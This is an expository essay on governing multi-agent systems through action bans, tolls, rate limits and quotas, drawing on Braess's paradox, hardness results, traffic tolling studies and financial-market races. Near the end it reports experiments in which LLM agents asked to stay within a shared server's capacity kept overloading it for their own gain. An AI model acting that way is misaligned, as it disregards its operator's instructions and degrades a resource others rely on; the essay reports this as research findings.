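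Oesterle and Sharon avoided it by testing SOAR on games with simple payoff formulas. They ran the Cournot game at 191 market sizes, and each time SOAR raised profits by about 12.5% and removed about 25% of the actions, as theory predicts. The search was slow for such a small problem. The game above would take about 98,000 calls to the oracle, according to the curve they fitted to their run counts.

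They also tested a version of Braess's paradox in which two players each decide what share of their traffic to send over the cross-link. A parameter sets how attractive the cross-link is. A ban helps when that parameter is in a middle range, and SOAR came close to the best possible result there. The amount of choice players lost varied much more than in the Cournot game. Where selfish play does the most damage, their formulas imply that a ban can raise welfare by about 6%, but only by forbidding practically every share except zero.

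### How a ban can backfire

A useful ban must target an action that agents currently use, but banning the one everyone is crowding into can go wrong. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives a game in which it does. Both players face the same payoffs, so six combinations of actions cover the whole game.

| What the two players choose | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both *c* | 4 each | 8 |
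| One *c*, one *b* | 6 for *c*, 3 for *b* | 9 |
| Both *b* | 2 each | 4 |
| Both *a* | 1 each | 2 |
| One *a*, one *b* | 1 for *a*, nothing for *b* | 1 |
| One *a*, one *c* | Nothing for either | 0 |

If both players choose *c*, they get 4 each, for a total of 8, and neither gains by switching. The best possible total is 9, which requires one player to choose *b* and the other *c*. A designer might conclude that too many agents are choosing *c* and forbid it. The players then move to *b* and get 2 each, so the total falls from 8 to 4, because both of the better outcomes require at least one player to choose *c*.

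With these payoffs, both players choosing *a* is also an equilibrium, with a total of only 2, whether or not *c* is banned. Oesterle and colleagues mistakenly call the outcome at *c* the only pure equilibrium. By their own measure, the worst equilibrium, forbidding *c* leaves the target at 2. Forbidding *a* would raise it to 8, although they present the game as one where no restriction helps. Oesterle (2024) repeats these payoffs in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*.

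Changing the payoff when both players choose *a* from 1 each to −1 each repairs the game, because that outcome is then no longer stable. Both choosing *c* becomes the only equilibrium before the ban, and both choosing *b* the only one after it, so the ban does lower the target from 8 to 4. No restriction raises the target in the repaired game, so the designer should impose none.

The same ban can also help at one time and hurt at another. Oesterle and colleagues joined two Braess networks so that they share some roads. Closing a particular road cuts travel time from 17 to 15 when most drivers make one of the two main trips, but raises it from 25 to 26 when most make the other. This supports closures that change with demand. The effect also depends on the number of agents. Closing the bridge in the road game helps when there are 18 agents but hurts when there are 10.

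### Why it is hard to choose which roads to close

Suppose a designer knows how much traffic a road network carries, where it is going, and how each road slows down as it fills. For any given set of closures, a computer can quickly work out where selfish drivers end up. The difficulty is the number of possible sets, which is more than a billion for a network of 30 roads.

*On the severity of Braess's Paradox* (Roughgarden, 2006) shows the limits of algorithms that choose road closures without trying every set. When travel times are linear functions of traffic, everyone is making the same trip, and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, travel time with every road open is at most 4/3 of what it would be with the best set of closures. This follows from the 4/3 limit on the price of anarchy. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better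 ratio, so none has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving every road open.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, outlines the proof, which hides a Braess network inside a known hard puzzle. The puzzle gives a network of one-way roads with two starting points, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and two end points, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The task is to decide whether there is a path from *s*₁ to *t*₁ and another from *s*₂ to *t*₂ that never pass through the same junction. Now make all these roads free, and add an origin and a destination with four more roads, where *x* is the share of traffic on the road:

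| Added road | Cost |
|---|---|
| Origin to *s*₁ | 1 |
| Origin to *s*₂ | *x* |
| *t*₁ to destination | *x* |
| *t*₂ to destination | 1 |

If two separate paths exist, the designer can close every other road in the middle. Drivers then have two routes, each with a travel time of 1 + *x*, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. They split evenly, so each driver's travel time is 3/2. If the paths must meet somewhere, a driver can start at *s*₂, change paths at the shared junction and leave through *t*₁. This shortcut is the bridge from Braess's paradox, and its travel time is 2 when everyone takes it. Closing roads to remove it also cuts one of the original routes, so the travel time is 2 whichever roads the designer closes.

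The best achievable cost is therefore 3/2 if the puzzle has a solution and 2 if it doesn't, which is 4/3 times as high. If an algorithm always found a network whose cost was less than 4/3 of the best achievable, that cost would be below 2 exactly when the puzzle had a solution, so the algorithm would determine whether a solution exists. Even telling a network with no paradox from one with the worst possible paradox is therefore NP-hard.

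When travel times rise linearly with traffic, this hardness does limited harm, because a designer who closes nothing ends up with travel times at most a third longer than the best closures would give. The loss can be larger on shared servers, where delays climb steeply near capacity. For travel times that can rise in any way with traffic, Roughgarden shows that the factor of 4/3 becomes half the number of junctions, or 50 in a network of 100 junctions. This is both the largest factor by which closures can cut travel time and the best guarantee a fast method can give. Savings that large need many closures, because closing *k* roads can cut travel time by a factor of at most *k* + 1, so a single closure can at most halve it.

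Some systems are only as fast as their slowest stage, as when an agent streams data through a chain of services. *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* (2012) studies this case, treating the delay on a route as the delay on its slowest road. The paper proves that, even when delays grow linearly with traffic, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of the best set of road closures that grows with the size of the network, so the limit of 4/3 does not apply. It also gives an algorithm that comes close to the best set of closures, provided that every road still used under those closures carries a fair amount of traffic.

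These results are for the worst case, and a real network may be much easier. They also matter little when there are few options, because a platform with three optional tools has only seven non-empty combinations to compare.

### When the designer does not know the payoffs

Roughgarden's designer has complete information and is limited only by computing time. The provider of a shared service usually knows less. It can measure its own queues, but not how much each user values a fast answer or what else the agents could do.

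Usage logs show which actions agents use once they have settled into a bad equilibrium, and a ban that spares all of those actions won't move them. But the logs cannot show whether banning a popular action would help. In Oesterle and Sharon's game every player uses *b*, and banning it doubles welfare, whereas in the repaired version of the other game every player uses *c*, and banning it halves welfare. The two logs would look the same, because the games differ in outcomes that never occur while the popular action is available.

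A simple rule may work even if the regulator knows the payoffs only roughly. In the Cournot game, suppose the regulator sets the cap at 27 because it believes the highest price buyers will pay is 120. The cap still helps the firms if the true figure is anywhere between 93 and 174. SOAR's gap, which looked like the least intrusive restriction when the payoffs were known, is much more sensitive to error. If the true figure is 132, 10% higher than the regulator believed, the firms would together earn 3,200 with no ban and 3,564 under the cap. With the gap, one firm moves to its upper edge while the other stays at 27, and together they earn about 3,160, which is less than with no ban.

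Designers can also find rules by trial and error. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) contrasts traditional rule design, which assumes known payoffs, with running agents in an environment to see which rules work. In Oesterle's thesis, a program similarly observes the agents and adjusts their allowed actions without access to their inner workings. Oesterle does not expect an efficient way to learn the best policy in general, because the agents keep adapting while the program learns, so he develops methods for narrower classes of problems.

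*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when a group of trained agents does worse after a developer gives them an extra tool, the lower result may be the correct equilibrium of the larger game rather than a sign of faulty training. In that case, more training would not help.

The number of trials is also a practical limit. With ten optional tools and one day per trial, testing all 1,023 non-empty combinations would take almost three years, while testing the tools one at a time would take ten days. *Detecting Braess Routes* (2021) uses a similar shortcut for traffic, searching greedily for harmful routes and removing them from the navigation system one by one.

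Testing options one at a time can miss a harmful option that has a duplicate. If two identical bridges joined L to R in the road game, closing either one would change nothing, because all 18 agents would use the other. A designer who kept only the closures that helped would therefore leave both bridges open. Two connectors that do the same job would also pass such a test, so a provider should switch off close substitutes together.

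## Closing an option compared with charging for it

Closing the bridge brings the total cost of the 18 trips down to 5,400, slightly above the 5,360 possible if a few agents still cross. A uniform ban can't produce that mix because it stops every agent from crossing. A charge for crossing might produce it, if a few agents pay and the rest keep to the ordinary routes.

### Paying for the delay an agent causes

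A marginal-cost toll charges each agent for the delay its trip causes to everyone else. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. On a road that takes 10 minutes times the number of agents on it, each agent adds 10 minutes to the trip of every other agent there. With *n* agents on the road, the toll is therefore the monetary value of 10(*n* − 1) minutes. The 210-minute roads and the bridge have no toll, because an extra agent on them slows nobody down.

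An agent's travel time plus its tolls now equals the amount its trip adds to the total travel time. An agent therefore gains by switching routes only if the switch also lowers that total, and in this game the agents can settle only where the total is 5,360. The table shows the case where two agents cross.

| | Cost to each agent on an ordinary route | Cost to each agent on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
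| Bridge open, no tolls | (nobody there) | 360 |
| Bridge closed | 300 | (closed) |
| Tolls, provider keeps the money | 310 + 90 = 400 | 200 + 180 = 380 |
| Tolls, provider refunds 100 to each agent | 300 | 280 |

If the provider keeps the money, all 18 agents are worse off than they were with no tolls. If it shares the 1,800 it collects equally among them, 16 agents are just as well off as they would be under the closure, and the other two save 20 each.

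Tolls can also help where no closure would. *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of Pigou's with two roads. The highway always takes an hour, and the shortcut takes an hour multiplied by the share of traffic on it. Everyone takes the shortcut, so the trip takes an hour, and closing either road would not change that. A toll worth half an hour on the shortcut sends half the drivers to the highway, and the average trip falls to 45 minutes. Here too, drivers gain only if they get the money back, because time and toll together still add up to an hour on both roads.

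### Setting tolls from travel times alone

To calculate a marginal-cost toll in advance, a provider has to know how many agents will come, how much traffic each road can carry and how quickly delays grow. *Network-Wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Sharon, Levin and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which marginal-cost tolls made traffic worse when demand or capacity was uncertain.

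Their alternative, delta-tolling, needs only the current travel time on each road, *t*, and the travel time when the road is empty, *T*. At each update, the toll becomes

new toll = *R* × *β*(*t* − *T*) + (1 − *R*) × old toll

where *β* and *R* are constants that the provider tunes. To see why this works, set *R* to 1 and suppose that travel time follows a standard formula from road planning, *t* = *T* + *av*^*β*, where *v* is the number of vehicles. One more vehicle adds *βav*^(*β*−1) to the travel time of each of the *v* vehicles, or *βav*^*β* in total. That is *β*(*t* − *T*), so the measured delay gives the marginal-cost toll without anyone having to know *a* or count the vehicles. In the road game, *β* is 1 and the toll is 10*n*. This is 10 too high, because the formula treats each agent as negligibly small, but the agents still reach 5,360.

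The constant *R* limits how quickly the tolls change. Suppose that drivers in Pigou's network all choose a route based on the latest reading. The shortcut looks empty and free, so they all take it, and its toll jumps. They then all take the highway, the toll drops to zero, and the cycle repeats. Some of the GPT-4o agents swung between routes similarly when they looked only at the previous round. A small *R* makes the toll change gradually, but it also makes the toll respond more slowly when traffic changes.

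Sharon and colleagues tested the rule in traffic simulations of Sioux Falls and downtown Austin, and it worked best with *R* at about 1/10,000. The average trip fell 19% in Sioux Falls, from 24.7 to 19.9 minutes, and 24% in Austin, from 20.7 to 15.6 minutes. The paper reports 24% and 32%, apparently because it divides by the shorter times. In a simpler simulation that lets traffic exceed a road's capacity, the savings were only about 4% and 0.6%. The more detailed simulations that produced the larger savings include queues that block the roads behind them, so they more closely resemble an overloaded server that holds up every service waiting on it.

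Delta-tolling does not require knowing where agents are going, but it assumes that they weigh money against time. Other ways of setting incentives require more information. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a designer tries out rewards and charges on simulated agents before using them on real ones. The method handled 2,000 agents in one experiment, but the designer must know the agents' goals or have a good approximation of them. A provider whose service is open to strangers' agents will often lack this information.

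Delta-tolling can never charge for the bridge itself because, as Oesterle and colleagues point out, a link that takes the same time however many agents use it never has a delay. It charges for the roads at either end instead, and an agent that crosses pays both tolls.

A provider that already knows the bridge is the problem can do better by charging for it directly. Any flat fee worth between 90 and 110 minutes gives the best total. With a fee of 105, two agents cross and spend the equivalent of 305 minutes each, including the fee, while the others spend 310. All of them are better off than at 360, even without a refund. The provider collects the equivalent of 210 minutes in fees instead of 1,800.

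### Tolls and closures on the same roads

Oesterle and colleagues compared delta-tolling with closures in simulated traffic. They searched random networks for one in which closing a single road helps, and chose one with 59 junctions. Each agent took the quickest route it could find and reconsidered at every junction. Under tolls, it minimised travel time plus the toll multiplied by its "value of money", the amount of time one unit of toll was worth to it. The researchers drew this value at random from 0, 1, 2 and 5, so about a quarter of the agents ignored tolls.

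Over ten runs, both methods cut average travel time by about 3%, but agents who valued money more had longer trips only under tolls. Each extra point in an agent's value of money was associated with a trip 0.74 time steps longer, so an agent with a value of 5 travelled about 3.7 steps longer than one with a value of 0, on trips that averaged around 17. The difference per point was 0.0 under closures and −0.01 with no intervention. Oesterle reports the same pattern on two more random networks, with differences of 0.52 and 0.51 under tolls and 0.0 under closures.

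The researchers also used generalised Braess graphs, which stack several Braess networks so that each trip has its own best set of closures. Closures beat tolls there by a few percentage points. In the smaller networks, the agents that cared most about money had longer trips than those that cared least, but in the larger networks they had shorter ones.

The comparison favours closures because the researchers knew in advance which roads to close, whereas delta-tolling started without that knowledge and had to work from travel times. They had also picked the random network because a closure helps there. The 3% result shows that a well-chosen closure can match tolls, but gives little indication of how often a provider would find one.

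They add that tolling does much worse on the Braess graphs if the tolls count as a cost. This objection is fair when the provider keeps the money. Sharon and colleagues assume that the money goes back to drivers, for instance through lower taxes, and do not count it as a loss.

### When demand shifts

A provider can know the network and still close the wrong road if it doesn't know where agents are going. In the two joined Braess networks of Oesterle and colleagues, the closure that helps the first trip slows the second, and another closure does the opposite. This happens because the trips share a road that is an ordinary route for the first and the harmful cross-link for the second.

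| What is closed | Travel time, first trip | Travel time, second trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 25 |
| The first trip's cross-link | 15 | 26 |
| That link and the shared road | 18 | 24 |

Each column assumes that most agents are making that trip. If the provider makes either closure permanent, agents will be worse off than with no closure when demand shifts to the other trip. A shared connector could cause the same problem if it slows interactive jobs during the day but helps overnight batch jobs.

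A fixed toll can also be wrong, because the right toll can depend on how many drivers are going to each destination. In a variant of Pigou's example, Sharon and colleagues add drivers with a second destination, which the highway reaches in half an hour. The right toll on the shortcut is then worth a quarter of an hour of a driver's time if fewer than a quarter of drivers are going to the first destination, and half an hour if more than half are.

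The effect of some fees adjusts automatically to the number of agents. In the road game, a flat bridge fee of 105 lets all ten agents cross when there are only ten, which is the best arrangement for that number, but it lets only two cross when there are 18. The ten agents still need a refund to be better off than with the bridge closed, because each has a total cost of 305, including the fee, compared with 260 under a closure.

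### Controllers that learn what to forbid

If the right closure changes with demand, a program could watch the agents and adjust the rules. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, built a controller that knows nothing about what the agents want. He tested it in a simulated smart home where several agents operate the windows, heating, lights and other devices, and the controller's aim is to keep the heating off while a window is open. It works as follows:

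1. Count how often each agent has taken each action in each state of the house.
2. Treat those frequencies as the probabilities of what each agent will do next.
3. Calculate how likely each combination of actions is to lead to a violation.
4. Forbid the single action, by one agent, that contributes most to the risk. Repeat until the risk falls below a set limit.

The controller always allows agents to do nothing. Without it, the house was in violation 25% of the time. The controller reduced this substantially and needed to forbid fewer actions as it learned. However, it considers every combination of the agents' actions. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 combinations, and 18 have about 100 trillion.

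The simulated agents also followed fixed habits and never reacted to the rules. The controller assumes that when one action is forbidden, an agent will choose among the others in the same proportions as before. This assumption doesn't help in a game like the one where banning *c* moves both players to the worse action *b*, because players who have always chosen *c* leave no record of other choices.

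Reinforcement learning drops this assumption by letting the controller observe the effects of its own rules. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues tested such a controller on agents arranged in a circle. Each agent played a card and saw only its own card and those of its two neighbours. Agents earned a reward for matching their neighbours, while the controller earned one only when every agent played the same card. The controller could forbid cards, but it always gave the same rules to agents that saw the same cards.

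With 5 agents and 3 cards, the agents nearly solved the task without a controller. With 15 agents and 7 cards, they never succeeded without a controller but often succeeded with one. With 20 agents and 10 cards, only four of the ten runs with a controller reached full agreement in more than about 15–20% of rounds. The controller forbade roughly half the cards in those runs. When the researchers penalised the controller for restricting agents, it dropped nearly all its rules early in training and often failed to find any that worked.

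The researchers also tried a version they call full control, which did worse on the larger problems. The controller had the same powers as before, but agents now earned a reward only when the whole circle matched. The result therefore shows the value of giving agents local feedback more than that of leaving them free.

The card game is also an easy case for a controller, because the agents' goals nearly match its own. In the road game, an agent's goal is to cross regardless of what the controller prefers, and the other agents must divide between two routes. Oesterle expects agents with such conflicting goals to adapt to get around the rules. He also warns that each new rule may cause a period of erratic behaviour, and that its real effect appears only after the agents settle. A controller may therefore draw the wrong conclusion if it judges a rule too early, but waiting leaves it with few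 observations to learn from. Operators may also object to rules that change without warning and that nobody can explain.

### When a ban is safer than a fee

Providers rarely know exactly what an action is worth to agents, so any fee or limit they set might be wrong. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a wrong fee or a wrong limit does more damage. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that a pollution tax fixes what the last unit of reduction costs but leaves the amount of reduction uncertain, and a quota does the reverse.

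The same reasoning applies to requests to a server. Suppose that the *q*-th most valuable request per second is worth 100 − *q* cents to the agent that sends it. The provider is unsure of the 100, which could equally well be 80 or 120. Each request also delays others, and the harm from the *q*-th is 4*q* cents on a server near its limit or *q*/4 cents on one with room to spare. The provider sets its fee or cap to suit the middle value of 100.

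| | Harm rises steeply (4*q*) | Harm rises gently (*q*/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of requests, if demand is low or high | 16 or 24 | 64 or 96 |
| Requests under the fee | 0 or 40 (fee of 80) | 60 or 100 (fee of 20) |
| Requests under the cap | 20 | 80 |
| Average loss from the fee | 640 | 10 |
| Average loss from the cap | 40 | 160 |

*Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) gives the general formula. Applied to this example, it shows that a fee beats a cap by *σ*²(*b* − *h*)/(2*b*²) on average, where *σ*² is the variance of the provider's error about the value of requests (400 in the table), *b* is how quickly that value falls with each further request, and *h* is how quickly the harm rises. If harm rises faster than value falls, the cap does better on average.

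This is why the argument can favour prices for greenhouse gases and limits for servers. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that a price yields several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit for greenhouse gases. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the atmosphere, so the harm from each further tonne hardly changes. When a server is near saturation, the harm from each further request rises sharply.

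Weitzman's formula also assumes that the provider can put probabilities on its own errors. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, drops that assumption and judges each policy by its worst case among the probabilities that seem possible. By that standard, the best permit scheme beats the best tax when there is severe uncertainty about how quickly the cost of cutting emissions rises. A provider facing new kinds of agents may be in a similar position, because it has little evidence of how strongly they would respond to a fee.

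These arguments support a well-chosen cap, but not necessarily a ban, which is a cap of zero. In the steep case above, banning all requests would lose 1,040 on average, more than even the badly set fee. The example also assumes that the cap admits the most valuable requests first, which a server that takes requests in order of arrival would not do.

A ban is safe in the road game because the bridge saves little time even when agents use it well. Closing it makes total travel time 40 minutes longer than under the best arrangement. If the fee is worth less than 30 minutes, all 18 agents use the bridge, and the total is 1,120 minutes longer than under the best arrangement. A fee worth more than 110 minutes empties the bridge, which has the same effect as a ban. A provider that expects about 18 agents but is unsure of the right fee would therefore do better to set it too high than too low.

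### Operators with unequal budgets

A fee deters some operators' agents more than others. Suppose crossing the bridge costs one dollar. For nine agents with wealthy operators, a dollar is worth 25 minutes, and for the other nine it is worth 250. The wealthy operators' agents all cross, because crossing always saves at least 30 minutes. The others never cross and split five and four between the ordinary routes.

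The wealthy operators' agents then travel for 270 minutes, and the others for 340 or 350. If the bridge were closed, every trip would take 300 minutes. The fee therefore lets the wealthy operators buy a faster trip than they would have under a ban, and leaves the others with a slower one.

Refunds can reverse this result. If the provider shares the nine dollars equally, each agent gets 50 cents, which is worth 125 minutes to an operator with little money. Subtracting this leaves those operators' agents with the equivalent of 215 or 225 minutes. The agents that crossed are at 282.5, counting the fee and the refund, so every operator is now better off than under the ban by its own valuation. Total travel time is still higher, at 5,540 minutes against 5,400, and the refund doesn't help a user who needs an answer quickly.

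Some agents may not respond to a fee. The operator pays it, and the agent considers the cost only if the operator has given it a budget or told it how much time is worth. An agent told only to finish quickly would act like those in the traffic experiment that placed no value on money. A server that refuses the request stops this agent just as it stops any other.

A regulator can also ration access without charging for it. Oesterle suggests opening a motorway entrance to each car at random, say 30% of the time, so that all drivers face the same odds whatever their budget. At the bridge, giving each agent a one-in-six chance of crossing would let three across on average. Letting any number up to six across does at least as well as closing the bridge, provided the remaining agents divide evenly between the two ordinary routes.

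## Rate limits and quotas on shared resources

A rate limit caps how often one agent or operator may take an action in a given period, but it doesn't limit how many agents act. A rule that gives each agent a one-in-six chance of crossing a bridge has the same weakness. It lets about three agents cross when 18 are travelling and about 30 when 180 are. A quota instead caps how many agents, or how much total use, a resource admits at once.

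### How a token bucket works

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket, which is a running count of how many requests a sender may still make. It works as follows:

1. Each sender starts with a full bucket of *B* tokens.
2. The service adds tokens at a steady rate *r* and discards any that would overflow the bucket.
3. Each request uses up one token.
4. If less than one token is left, the service refuses the request, holds it until a token is available, or handles it at lower priority.

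Suppose the bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three seconds, and an agent sends one request per second. The table follows an example in *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, but uses seconds instead of milliseconds.

| Time of request (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Result | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |

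The agent can send a short burst of requests but can't sustain it, because at most 4 + *t*/3 requests get through in any *t* seconds. A service can also give each sender two buckets, a small one that limits bursts and a large one that limits the long-run average.

A token bucket can refuse requests while the server has room for them, because an idle sender's allowance does not pass to anyone else. Fair queuing, another way of dividing capacity, shares what idle senders leave unused among the active ones.

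### Why limiting each agent does not limit the total

If *N* agents each have a bucket with rate *r* and size *B*, together they can send *Nr* requests per second on average and *NB* in a single burst. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second, and each agent's bucket gains one token per second and holds ten. Fifty agents average at most 50 requests per second, half the server's capacity, but if they all empty full buckets at once, the server needs five seconds to clear the 500 requests. With 200 agents, the average can reach 200 requests per second, and the queue grows for as long as they sustain that rate, even though every agent obeys its limit.

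It is hard for the provider to tighten the limit correctly as agents arrive. Envoy's *Global rate limiting*, part of the manual for a program that routes traffic between services, covers cases where many machines send requests to a few. A limit on each sender that is loose enough for normal traffic is usually too loose to protect the servers once they start to slow down. The manual recommends one limit on all senders combined. This caps total requests however many agents there are, and an operator no longer benefits from running more of them, although a few busy agents may use up the whole allowance.

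Even a limit on the total rate may not be enough if requests start to take longer. A server that receives 100 requests per second has 200 in progress if each takes two seconds, and 1,000 if each takes ten. A quota on requests in progress prevents this build-up. Agents can also add load by retrying refused requests. If they retry each of 100 refused requests three times, they make 400 attempts in total. Envoy's *Circuit breaking* describes a quota that limits this load by capping how many retries can be outstanding to a whole group of servers.

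Recent outages at GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code, show how fast demand can grow. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* ("AI has broken through GitHub") (宇航猿, 2026) reports that the site handled about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million in one week of 2026, and attributes the growth to AI agents. In August, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a new traffic peak had caused "capacity failures". The peak overloaded the machines that distribute incoming traffic, and the failure spread from one component to the next in an incident that lasted almost eight hours, according to *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026).

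In March 2026, Stein still considered the flooding of public websites by agents mostly theoretical. The GitHub outages are cases of overload, not Braess-like loss, and growth did not trigger all of them. One in February began after engineers shortened a cache's refresh time from 12 hours to 2. But GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, named poor protection against abnormal clients as one of three underlying causes, along with rapid growth and services so closely linked that local failures spread. GitHub is redesigning its systems for 30 times the scale, and its owner, Microsoft, has reportedly turned to Amazon for help (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*).

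### A quota on the bridge

In the road game, a quota can do slightly better than a ban. Suppose *b* of the 18 agents cross the bridge and the rest split evenly between the two ordinary routes. Each of the two congestible roads then carries 9 + *b*/2 agents. An agent on the bridge uses both roads and pays 180 + 10*b*. An agent on an ordinary route uses one of them and pays 300 + 5*b*. The total cost is

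*b*(180 + 10*b*) + (18 − *b*)(300 + 5*b*) = 5,400 − 30*b* + 5*b*²

| Places on the bridge | Cost to each agent that crosses | Cost to each other agent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ban) | – | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 5,360 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 5,400 |
| 10 | 280 | 350 | 5,600 |
| 18 (no limit) | 360 | – | 6,480 |

An odd number of places adds 5 to the formula, because the remaining agents can't split evenly, so three places also give 5,360.

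Compared with a ban, a quota of two places saves only 40 of 5,400 total minutes, and the gain is uneven. The two agents that cross save 100 minutes each, while the other 16 lose 10 each. If the same two always crossed, the other 16 would prefer the ban, so the places have to rotate. Over nine rounds, each agent can cross once and take an ordinary route eight times, averaging about 297.8 minutes a trip.

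A quota fixes how many agents cross the bridge, but the best number depends on how many want to cross. With *n* agents and *b* places, the total cost is 5(*n* + *b*)² + 210(*n* − *b*), which is lowest at *b* = 21 − *n* if that number lies between 0 and *n*. Within that range, each additional agent lowers the best quota by one. With 10 agents, everybody should cross, and with 21 or more, nobody should. If a provider set four places for 18 agents and 36 arrived, the total cost would be 14,720, compared with 14,040 under a ban.

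The provider also has to decide who gets the places. If it admits whoever asks first, agents have reason to ask early and often. With two places, crossing saves an agent 110 minutes compared with the ordinary routes, so getting a place may be worth a lot of effort. Agents could then use up part of what the quota saves by competing for places.

### What stock exchanges learned from races

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When a price moves on one exchange, offers on another are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach them takes the profit. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this race between Chicago, where traders buy and sell futures on the S&P 500 share index, and New York, where they trade a fund that tracks the same index. The typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by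 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. Each firm had reason to pay for a faster connection, but once its rivals did too, they had all spent more to compete for the same profit.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price. Being a microsecond faster rarely matters under this rule, so traders have to compete on price. A server could similarly collect requests for a second and then fill its quota by lottery.

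Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the races using messages from the London Stock Exchange, including those of traders who lost. In their 2015 data, each large company's shares had about one race per minute, typically decided by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%. That figure is a forecast of what batch auctions could save, and exchanges have been slow to adopt them. In March 2020, Taiwan's exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading.

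Speed bumps are delays that an exchange adds on purpose. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update certain orders automatically before fast traders can exploit those orders' old prices. The delay is the same for every trader, so it does not change who arrives first.

A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, introduced a less uniform version in 2015. It imposed a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accept an existing offer, but exempted certain orders that only post new offers. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that this helped traders who posted offers on Alpha but raised trading costs across the market. A 2018 Bank of Canada study by Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's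 effect harder to isolate.

Circuit breakers in financial markets halt trading after a large price move. In software, they stop requests to a failing service. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading in a major futures contract paused for five seconds just before its price began to recover. The timing suggests that even a short halt can interrupt a spiral between automated traders, although one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

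Halts can also hasten the event they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when a main share index moved 5% and an early close at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, although investors were already nervous. A shared daily quota for AI agents could cause a similar rush if agents can see that it is about to run out.

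### What agents do without an enforced quota

Instead of imposing a quota, an operator can tell agents the capacity and ask them to stay within it. Huang and colleagues tried this with five agents that shared a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, an agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². When all five agents asked for 4 units, each received 4, but when all five asked for 8, each received only 8 × (20/40)² = 2.

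This rule creates a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that asks for 8 while the others ask for 4 receives about 5.6, and the others drop to about 2.8. Asking for 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. Huang and colleagues tested three prompts, which told agents to put their own work first, to put staying within capacity first, or to pursue both goals without ranking them. Agents overloaded the server least severely when their own work did not come first, but they kept overloading it under all three prompts, even though they received reports of the overload.

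The researchers suggest that hard constraints may be necessary. A cap of 4 units per agent would give each of the five agents twice as much computing power as it gets when all ask for 8. But if five more agents joined under the same cap, the ten would request 40 units in total and receive 1 each.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested commercial models in groups of three or four, over 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the resource's capacity and the size of their group. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin toss would have done so in 31.25%. The researchers warn that model size may not explain the gap, because the runs also differed in other ways.

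The coin-toss benchmark also involves more restraint than the game rewards. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or for staying away when it was overloaded. If four agents choose independently with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to request the resource about 65% of the time, which overloads it in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to what self-interest predicts, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

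Temperament made a larger difference. In groups of three with one place, agents prompted to be optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, while agents prompted to be cautious did so in 25%, about the same as independent random choice at the right rate. Across all the runs, however, about a quarter of the agents rarely requested the resource, and their longest spells without it averaged 73.5 rounds, so an operator that configures its agent to hold back may leave the places to others.

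In Johnson's contest, sophistication backfired when places were scarce. Seven agents competed for 1 to 6 places, using much smaller models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next number of requests from the recent ones, and a program turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. "Followers" requested a place with that probability, "anti-followers" did the opposite, and other agents fell in between. The main tests ran for 500 rounds from each of 20 random starts. The sophisticated populations did better than agents that tossed coins when there was room for more than about half the agents. This threshold stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

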